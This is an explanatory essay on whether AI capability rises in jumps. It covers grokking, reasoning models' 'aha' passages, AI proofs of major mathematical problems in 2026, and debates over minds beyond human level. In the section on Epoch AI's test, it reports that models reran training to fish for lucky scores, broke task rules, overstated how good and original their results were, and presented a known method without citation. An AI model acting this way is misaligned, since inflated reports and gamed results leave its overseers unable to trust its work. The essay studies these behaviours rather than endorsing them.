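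Once the researchers knew the method, they could measure how much the network relied on it throughout training. The network memorised its examples in about the first 1,400 passes through the data. Until about pass 9,400, it then relied more and more on rotations, but its answers to unseen examples were still mostly wrong because the memorised answers interfered. Training penalised large internal numbers, which memorising requires but the rotation method mostly does not, so the memorised answers eventually faded and the score on unseen examples rose sharply.

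This resembles the bartender riddle, where people began to connect the right ideas well before they had the answer. But Nanda and colleagues could find the gradual build-up only because they already understood the final method. Someone who didn't know about the rotations would have had little warning.

Grokking is clearest in small networks trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou (2025) reported signs of it in the ordinary training of a language model with seven billion parameters. It happened at different times for different groups of text, so it didn't make the whole model improve in a single jump.

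### "Aha" passages in written reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason mainly through rewards for correct final answers. Its score on a US school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71% during this training. An intermediate version once stopped in the middle of an equation, wrote that it was having "an aha moment", and started again from an earlier step. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had taught itself to reconsider its work.

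Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) then found that the model DeepSeek had started from already wrote such passages before this training. The trained model was also not clearly more accurate when it reconsidered than when it didn't, although that comparison is imperfect because a model may reconsider mostly when a problem is hard.

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro examined more than a million pieces of reasoning. Models rarely changed approach partway through, training didn't make them do so more often, and the changes seldom improved accuracy. However, accuracy did improve when the researchers made a model reconsider at points where it was unsure. In an earlier experiment by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop raised its score on a 30-question contest from 50% to 57%,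 a gain of only two correct answers.

Thinking for longer can therefore help, but the "aha" passages are poor evidence of a sudden insight. DeepSeek's graph shows the score climbing over thousands of training steps. People's reports of an "aha" are similarly poor evidence, because people report one even for answers they found on their first move.

### The mathematics of 2026

In early 2026, people usually described AI's mathematical ability by saying that every leading model could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI. Before the end of the year, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

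| Month in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI resolves the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry |
| June | Four AI systems between them solve seven of ten unpublished research problems |
| August | OpenAI publishes ten results on long-standing open problems |
| September | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids |
| October | OpenAI publishes 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems |
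| November | Anthropic releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis; Anthropic and OpenAI release proofs of VP ≠ VNP |

The June problems came from the First Proof project. According to Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had treated VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for their most famous open question (Herbst (2026), *167 Years, Then a Week*). VP ≠ VNP concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers in the same way as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. The proofs show that the number of arithmetic steps needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the grid.

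In October, OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372 of them (9%). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that it fully solved 63% of those 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell within six months. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best year brought four.

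Counterexamples seem to be a minority of AI's mathematical results, though there was some reason to suspect otherwise. A computer can refute a general claim by searching for one case where it fails, and The Algorithmic Bridge describes announcements, a week apart in July 2026, that a 30-year-old conjecture and a 153-year-old one were both false. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was also about a fifth (78 of 372). The rest are mostly proofs that something holds in every case, which a computer can't produce by trying cases one by one.

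### New ideas, known methods or long search?

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that they all lie on the line down its middle, at ½. Until October 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region at the edge of the strip, and that region gets narrower higher up.

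One of the October manuscripts ruled out every zero above ⅞ and, by symmetry, every zero below ⅛. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the standard prediction by at most about *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10¹⁶, that bound is around 10¹⁴, compared with around 10⁸ under the full hypothesis. The number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving something this strong without proving the whole hypothesis.

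Leech and colleagues quote an assessment that there was "nothing much" original in the proof. It contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by filtering out other numbers, but its main contribution, according to the manuscript, is making two existing methods of comparison work together, a combination no number theorist had found.

Roman Sauer recognised one of his own methods in the same release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes the method, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it, along with two papers that rely on it, to solve two seemingly unrelated problems. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also sees clever new ideas in these papers, and he expects mathematicians to put those ideas to other uses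 once they understand them.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), this took months of repeated work under expert guidance, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day.

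The proof builds on a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a related but easier problem. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and steered the work towards a tool called the theta lift, which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude then suggested applying the theta lift about √*x* times in a row, or about 1,000 times for primes up to a million, with each application imitating one more repeat.

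*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into one very hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from it. The estimate needs several large theories besides theta lifts. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize this problem because solving it should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between seemingly separate areas. The proof looks more like a new connection, but Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks it is too long and rough to tell yet whether its ideas will help elsewhere. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote a 265-page guide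 with the help of several AI models, and it still assumes thirteen statements without proof. Alpöge had a written version of about 60,000 pages, and admitted that most of it was probably unnecessary (Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Long search played a part too. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing the proof in an endless library and takes it off the shelf. He later agreed with a reader that this gave Alpöge too little credit. The comparison also understates what the search required, because there are too many possible texts for anyone to find a proof by checking them one by one. The search has to be guided by judgement about which texts are promising, and in people we would call that judgement mathematical ability.

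Whether AI has found a general insight like calculus depends on which problems become easier to solve as a result. Four other manuscripts in the October release already build on the ⅞ result. Alpöge recognised one of OpenAI's October arguments as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros, and his own timeline begins on the day of that release. This looks like a cascade, with one result making the next easier to reach, but it is still far from a method that any student can apply.

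### A training method that AI did not invent

AI did much worse when Epoch AI, a research group, asked it to invent something in its own field. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test built around SDPO, a training method that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of time on specialised AI chips and no internet access. They had to invent a new method that beat a strong existing one.

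On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. The figure fell to 15% after accounting for its much slower training and excluding gains that broke the task's rules. Even this improvement seemed to come from techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their reports, both models overstated how good and how original their results were.

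Having the idea was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra rebuilt part of the method without citing the source and got the highest score, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO and gave up after several bad results. In another test from November, five models missed the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research tasks (Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026)).

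The results differ from those in mathematics partly because a model can check each step of a proof cheaply and with certainty, while a training experiment is slow, expensive and noisy enough to make a useless method look good. The number of attempts was also very different. If an invention of this kind had the same 9% chance of success as OpenAI's October problems, two models would both fail about 82% of the time. OpenAI also used an unreleased model in October. So Epoch AI's test shows that these two models couldn't produce such an invention reliably, but it is weak evidence of how often a stronger model would succeed in thousands of attempts.

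### Training on the past

Epoch AI's test depended on the models not having seen the answer. Researchers can run the same kind of test on an older discovery by training a model only on text from before it. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has suggested stopping the text at 1911 and seeing whether the model arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) tried a modest version in materials science. They trained a simple program on the abstracts of scientific papers up to a given year, so that it learned which words appear in similar contexts. They then ranked materials by how closely the program associated them with the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. They repeated this for many cutoff years, and the program's top 50 suggestions were on average eight times as likely as other unstudied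 materials to appear in thermoelectric research within the next five years. This shows that old papers can contain hints that nobody has followed up. But the program only found new members of a known category, which is much less than devising a new theory of gravity.

Hassabis's test is much harder to run. Today's best models learn from trillions of words, and far less text survives from before 1911. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have trained a set of language models for studying history, called Ranke-4B, each on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text that ends in 1913 or at a later date. A model that small would probably fail to discover general relativity, even if its method of learning could do so at a larger scale. Success could also be misleading, because a misdated book or a modern preface might contain the answer. Astra's use of SDPO shows how easily a model can present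 something it has read as its own idea.

### What a burst of results implies

An AI can start solving many problems at once even if its ability rises steadily. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 open problems follows a bell curve, and a model solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability.

| The model's ability, compared with the average problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below | 5 |
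| 2 below | 91 |
| 1 below | 635 |
| Equal | 2,000 |

Ability rises by the same amount at each step, but the first step adds 86 solutions and the second adds 544, so an observer who counts solutions would see a sudden jump.

The real success rates fit this picture loosely. In *OpenAI, updated*, Calegari passes on a rumour that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get its ten results in August, a rate of 2%. Going from 2% to October's 9% takes a rise of only about 0.7 standard deviations on the bell curve. But OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. Rates that vary this much probably depend at least as much on which problems the company chose as on how good the model was.

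The size of the burst also reflects how many problems OpenAI could afford to try. At the rough prices Leech and colleagues give, 4,000 attempts would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. No one could have paid experts to spend weeks on each of 4,000 problems at the same time, so some of the problems may have been solvable for years. This can't explain the 32 famous problems on djbinder's list, since mathematicians discussed those most.

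By AI Impacts' measure, solving those 32 problems in half a year counts as more than 33 years of progress at the old rate. That is a large leap in output, but it came in stages. AI went from Olympiad problems to research problems that experts could solve, then to lesser-known open problems, and finally to the most famous ones, with a month or two between most stages. METR's time horizons grew quickly over the same period but without an obvious break.

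The results still surprised most people who had made forecasts. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. After Navier–Stokes was solved, a panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of the year. Steady progress could have surprised people this much, because nobody knew how difficult the problems were for AI. Before October, even recent progress was hard to judge. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that mathematics had probably sped up, but that nobody had a good way to measure by how much.

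A fairer test would give each new model the same problems and the same budget, and record how far it got on the ones it failed to solve. Epoch AI keeps a suitable list of 50 open problems. According to a comment on Understanding AI, AI had solved three of them by August, mostly less interesting ones. If later models make partial progress on many of the others before solving them, that would favour a steady rise in ability. If they go from no progress to full solutions on many at once, that would be much better evidence of a jump than the number of proofs published in one day.

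## Could a jump as large as the human one happen again above human level?

Even without a second jump as large as the human one, steady progress could carry AI far past the best people. Such a jump would require a mind that understands things people can't, just as people understand algebra and chimpanzees don't, or one whose achievements exceed humanity's by as much as humanity's exceed those of chimpanzees. Some philosophers and scientists think humans have already crossed the last threshold of this kind. Others think the world would limit what even a much better mind could do.

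### Can people already understand everything?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that any mind able to create explanations can eventually create every possible explanation. He compares this to writing numbers. Once people had ten digits and the rule that a digit's position sets its value, they could write any whole number, and no later notation could write more. He thinks human thought made a similar jump to universality. In his view, an AI might be faster and remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers and notes.

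A related argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, and proved that one such machine can imitate any other. If an AI's reasoning is a computation, a person with enough time and paper could carry out every step of it. But a language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word, so a person doing one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first.

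Yudkowsky replies that someone can carry out the steps without understanding them. Some people probably can't understand linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate von Neumann on paper tape and write down his proofs. They still wouldn't understand linear algebra, because the ideas would be represented on the tape and not in their brain. Even an immortal mouse would pass this test of universality, so passing it is weak evidence of how capable a mind is.

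This is a good reply to the argument from computation, but Deutsch's own claim is about understanding. He would say that the person could eventually learn linear algebra. Turing's theorem doesn't guarantee that. The comparison with numbers doesn't either, because a notation that can express every whole number still can't express one half until someone extends it.

Even if Deutsch is right about what people can eventually understand, they might take too long for it to matter. A person with notes might need a thousand years to work through an idea that requires relating fifty things at once, while a mind with a larger memory could take it in immediately. That difference would be enough for Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which he defines by what humans can't do in practice.

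### Questions that human minds may be closed to

Chomsky takes nearly the opposite view from Deutsch. The mind is a biological organ, so he expects it to have limits as well as strengths. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one where it must turn at every prime-numbered fork, because it can't form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't.

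In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that humans are "cognitively closed" to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness, meaning that our ways of forming concepts can never let us grasp it. People can observe their experiences by looking inward and brain cells by studying brains, but McGinn argues that neither method can lead to the link between them.

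Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that a rat can't even understand the question about prime numbers, while people can state the questions they supposedly can't answer. People may still be unable to answer a question they can state, but their ability to state it makes the comparison with animals less convincing. A long failure to answer a question is also weak evidence that it is beyond people. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years, and the proof uses mostly mathematics that people already had.

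If Chomsky and McGinn are right that some questions are beyond human understanding, a mind above human level could differ from ours in kind. An AI might not, though, because current models learn most of their concepts from human writing and could be unable to understand the same questions.

### Gains that can be had only once

A different reason for doubt is that better minds, even if possible, might not bring another gain as large. Yudkowsky presents this argument as a series of points and replies, starting with the fact that there are far more humans than chimpanzees and that humans communicate much better. The more of humanity's success we attribute to numbers and language, the less we can attribute to better individual brains. The obvious reply is that chimpanzees would never learn linear algebra however well they communicated, so better brains and better communication were both necessary.

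But speech and writing, which let thinking accumulate across populations and centuries, may still have been a one-time threshold of the kind Vinding described.

But humans, in Yudkowsky's words, "could be more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it". People share knowledge through slow speech and years of schooling, and nobody has found a way to train another Einstein. AI systems could copy a complete skill from one to another, or run thousands of copies of the best mind they have.

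The next objection is that accumulating the first 1% of a group's thinking may bring most of the benefit. He imagines groups that accumulate different shares of their thinking. The simplest way to quantify this is to multiply each group's size by the share it accumulates.

| Group | Share of thinking that accumulates | Total accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million minds | 0% | 0 |
| 1,000 minds | 1% | 10 |
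| 1,000 minds | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million minds | 1% | 1,000,000 |

A thousand minds that share a little outperform a hundred million that share nothing. If the hundred million also share a little, they outperform the thousand, even if the thousand share perfectly. Humans already share with each other, so a small group of AI systems might not overtake humanity just by communicating better.

That conclusion depends on the AI group staying small. If 100 million AI minds shared perfectly, they would accumulate a hundred times as much as the same number of people. Similarly, in the simple model of copying skills, raising the success rate of each copy from 99% to 99.9% makes a skill last ten times as long, just as raising it from 90% to 99% did. Yudkowsky also asks why, if writing had already brought most of the gains from communication, printing and the industrial revolution brought gains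 that seem even larger.

Yudkowsky finds the argument weaker still when the threshold is abstract thought. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so the characters live among fast computers but no superintelligences. Yudkowsky thinks that if there is such a final threshold, humans are below it. A mind past it could quickly give itself suitable concepts for almost any problem, for instance by rewriting its own program, while people struggle for years to learn concepts that others have already worked out.

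People can understand every future technology they have been able to think of, but this is weak evidence that they could understand all future technologies, because they could hardly have thought of the ones they couldn't understand. Stronger evidence would be if people had met a more capable mind and could follow everything it did.

Raw growth records can't settle the dispute, as Yudkowsky admits, because past gains would look the same whether or not more thresholds lie ahead. The further thresholds he names are plausible, and AI has partly crossed one, since developers can copy a trained model in minutes. But naming a threshold doesn't show how much anyone would gain by crossing it.

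### More minds, larger minds, faster minds or better ones

Yudkowsky expects the least from adding more minds, more from making minds larger or faster, and the most from improving how they think.

His evidence on numbers includes a 1999 chess game between world champion Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" on the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move and several young stars advising them. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. As Yudkowsky notes, the evidence is substantially weaker because Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions. Most of the voters were also much weaker players than Kasparov. Five thousand copies of Kasparov might have done much better, and AI companies can make copies of their models.

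People's brains already vary in size by more than 25%, and nobody with a brain 25% larger than average has become superintelligent, so a modest increase in size is not enough by itself.

Speed matters mainly for reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so a one-second thought can contain only about a hundred steps in sequence. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making a remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A 2013 computer processor could run a hundred times that many steps in sequence in a day. The processor's steps are far simpler, but brains can't run sequences nearly that long.

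Better ways of thinking rank first because they could improve everything else, though the recent history of AI only partly supports this ranking. Developers have improved their algorithms a great deal, but they have relied at least as much on using more compute.

### Slow experiments and harder ideas

A better mind must still gather evidence about the world, and that can take time. Particle physicists wait years for a new accelerator, and astronomers compete for hours on telescopes. Yudkowsky remarks that if every astronomer thought twice as fast, they would just be twice as frustrated. If a project is 80% thinking and 20% waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times as fast would make the whole project only about five times as fast.

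He doubts that most research is like astronomy. Many laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, which suggests that thinking is scarcer than equipment. If equipment became the bottleneck, researchers would also spend more on making it faster, but building it would take time. He compares this delay to one in Fermi's reactor, where about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fragments of split atoms. The reaction could grow only as fast as these neutrons arrived, so it doubled every two minutes. With the same *k* from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

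Protein research provides a partial test. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that if protein structures could be predicted by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (machines built from individual molecules) would probably follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020, after training on structures that biologists had spent decades working out in laboratories. Six years later, the nanotechnology has not arrived. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had in mind a superintelligence that would use such predictions, but it shows that much work can remain after AI solves what looked like the key problem.

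The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas also become harder to find. He cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that huge increases in computing power have brought only steady improvement at tasks such as chess.

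The chess example is less damaging than it looks because steady improvement in Elo means exponentially better odds of winning. For chips, an 18-fold rise over four decades is about 7% a year. If the number of AI researchers doubled every year, it would easily outpace a similar decline in what each one achieves, provided that the extra researchers did useful work and had enough computers for their experiments. Thorstad's argument is a good reason to expect less from each additional researcher, but it doesn't establish a level at which progress must stop.

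### How predictable is the world?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that few real tasks leave as much room above human ability as chess does. In forecasting, for example, much of the error comes from chance, which greater intelligence can't remove. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events.

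The tie between AI programs and professional forecasters in summer 2026 is consistent with that. But the professionals' lead had shrunk quickly before then, and the tie alone can't show whether AI has reached a ceiling or is on its way past them. Results from the next few seasons should help.

The mathematics of chaotic systems supports some limit on prediction. In weather forecasting, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a forecast by only about 20 days, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings.

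Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts such limits but sees little reason to think people are close to them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock once found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, and some psychologists concluded that the task was impossible. Tetlock later ran a forecasting contest in which the best volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information. The superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead. The contest's questions covered shorter periods than those in the earlier study, so the results don't conflict, but some of the error that people had blamed on an unpredictable world came from the forecasters.

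Expertise also depends on feedback. According to research that Sotala cites, weather forecasters and livestock judges become good at their jobs because they see similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, while parole officers and intelligence analysts often lack such feedback. An AI would have the same difficulty with questions that are unique or take decades to resolve, although many copies could pool what they learned from other questions.

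An advantage also doesn't require accurate prediction. Good poker players win money from bad ones over time, even though nobody can predict the cards. Sotala concludes that AI systems could plausibly become dominant within days or weeks. His argument is mostly that no known limit rules this out, which is much weaker than showing that it is likely.

### Chess and Go after humans lost

Chess gives the longest record of what happens when machines leave people behind. Under the Elo system, a player who leads by *d* points has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

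1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Lead in points | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Magnus Carlsen, for many years the top-rated human chess player, has a rating of about 2,840. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is rated around 3,650 on a widely used list. If the two scales matched, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish, perhaps by drawing two and losing the rest.

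The human and program rating scales probably don't match exactly, because testers rate programs almost entirely by games against other programs. Vinding used an estimate that puts perfect play about 700 points above the best human rating, or near 3,580. That is below Stockfish's rating, so at least one of these numbers must be misleading. The strongest programs also draw so many games from the normal starting position that testers often start them from unbalanced positions.

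Versions of the chess program Leela Chess Zero have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. People do better when the handicap is larger or they have more time, as one would expect if they differed from the program in degree.

Grandmasters can also learn from the machines. Lisa Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal numbers that distinguished the line of play it preferred from a worse one, and found positions that illustrated each pattern. Four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried some of these positions and then studied AlphaZero's moves. When they then tried new positions, all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before.

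This shows that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman program has discovered. But the study had only four participants and no comparison group. More importantly, the researchers had kept only patterns that they could teach to another AI program. This screened out ideas that were hard to pass on, so the study can't show whether AlphaZero has any that people can't learn.

Professional Go players, as a group, were not close to the limit of what human players could do before AlphaGo beat the best of them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to rate more than five million moves that professionals had made since 1950. The quality of their decisions had barely changed for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo's wins. The professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had tried in the same position before.

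Go programs can also lose to people when the position on the board is unusual. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Their program learned to lure KataGo into losing a large ring of stones, and won more than 97% of its games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Although people needed a program to find the weakness, the case shows that a very high rating against ordinary opponents doesn't mean superiority in every situation.

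Chess endgames are the closest example of a difference in kind. Computers have worked out every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them the winning side needs 549 perfect moves to force checkmate. Grandmasters can check that each move keeps the win, but they can't give a reason for most of them. Deutsch could answer that no shorter explanation exists. In that case, a machine could still win by using facts that have no explanation simple enough to be useful, even if people could understand everything that can be explained.

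The games show differences of degree, though very large ones. They are a poor test of whether a mind could form concepts that humans cannot grasp, since the rules are simple and people invented them.

### How to measure a mind above human level

Outside games, ability beyond the best people is hard to measure. Examiners can't easily write questions whose answers no one knows, and once models get nearly everything on a test right, their scores don't show which model is better.

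In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that needs no examiner. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight each time, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in four, perplexity falls to 4. The model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity, so lower is better for both.

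A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman described perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ" but didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

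Perplexity is an odd way to compare AI's abilities with people's. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predict the next word better than humans do. By this measure, AI passed humans years before it could do most of their work. An argument for a limit would therefore need other evidence about which abilities go with which perplexity. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

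Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from the exchange, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of ability.

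Ranking models by loss can even reverse their order by capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. A limit based on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. As thezvi points out, loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models became much more useful. It then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so someone who tracked only loss would have missed years of progress and then seen a leap.

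Kaplan also objects that companies could make their loss look worse without making the model weaker, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of the first problem. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. They still favour a limit as one measure among several, with independent auditors to catch such tricks.

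Pachocki himself raises another problem, which is that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make errors. Suppose loss falls from 1.8 to 1.7. The model has covered half of the remaining distance if the lowest possible loss is 1.6, but only a tenth if the lowest possible loss is 0.8. The same graph could therefore mean that AI is close to the limit of what it can learn from text or far from it.

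Kaplan suggests also tracking what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Above human level, the research speedup is easier to interpret than a test score because it compares the pace of research with and without AI. But measuring it requires estimating how fast people would have progressed without AI, which gets harder as they do less of the work.

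Problems with answers that are hard to find but easy to check also remain useful. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those factors takes more work. Proof checkers verify mathematical proofs in the same way on a vast scale, and they had confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before any person could follow all of it. Mathematicians are now trying to understand it. If they succeed, that will be one more example in Deutsch's favour. If AI keeps producing correct proofs that nobody can understand after years of study and patient explanation, that would be better evidence of a difference of kind than any score.
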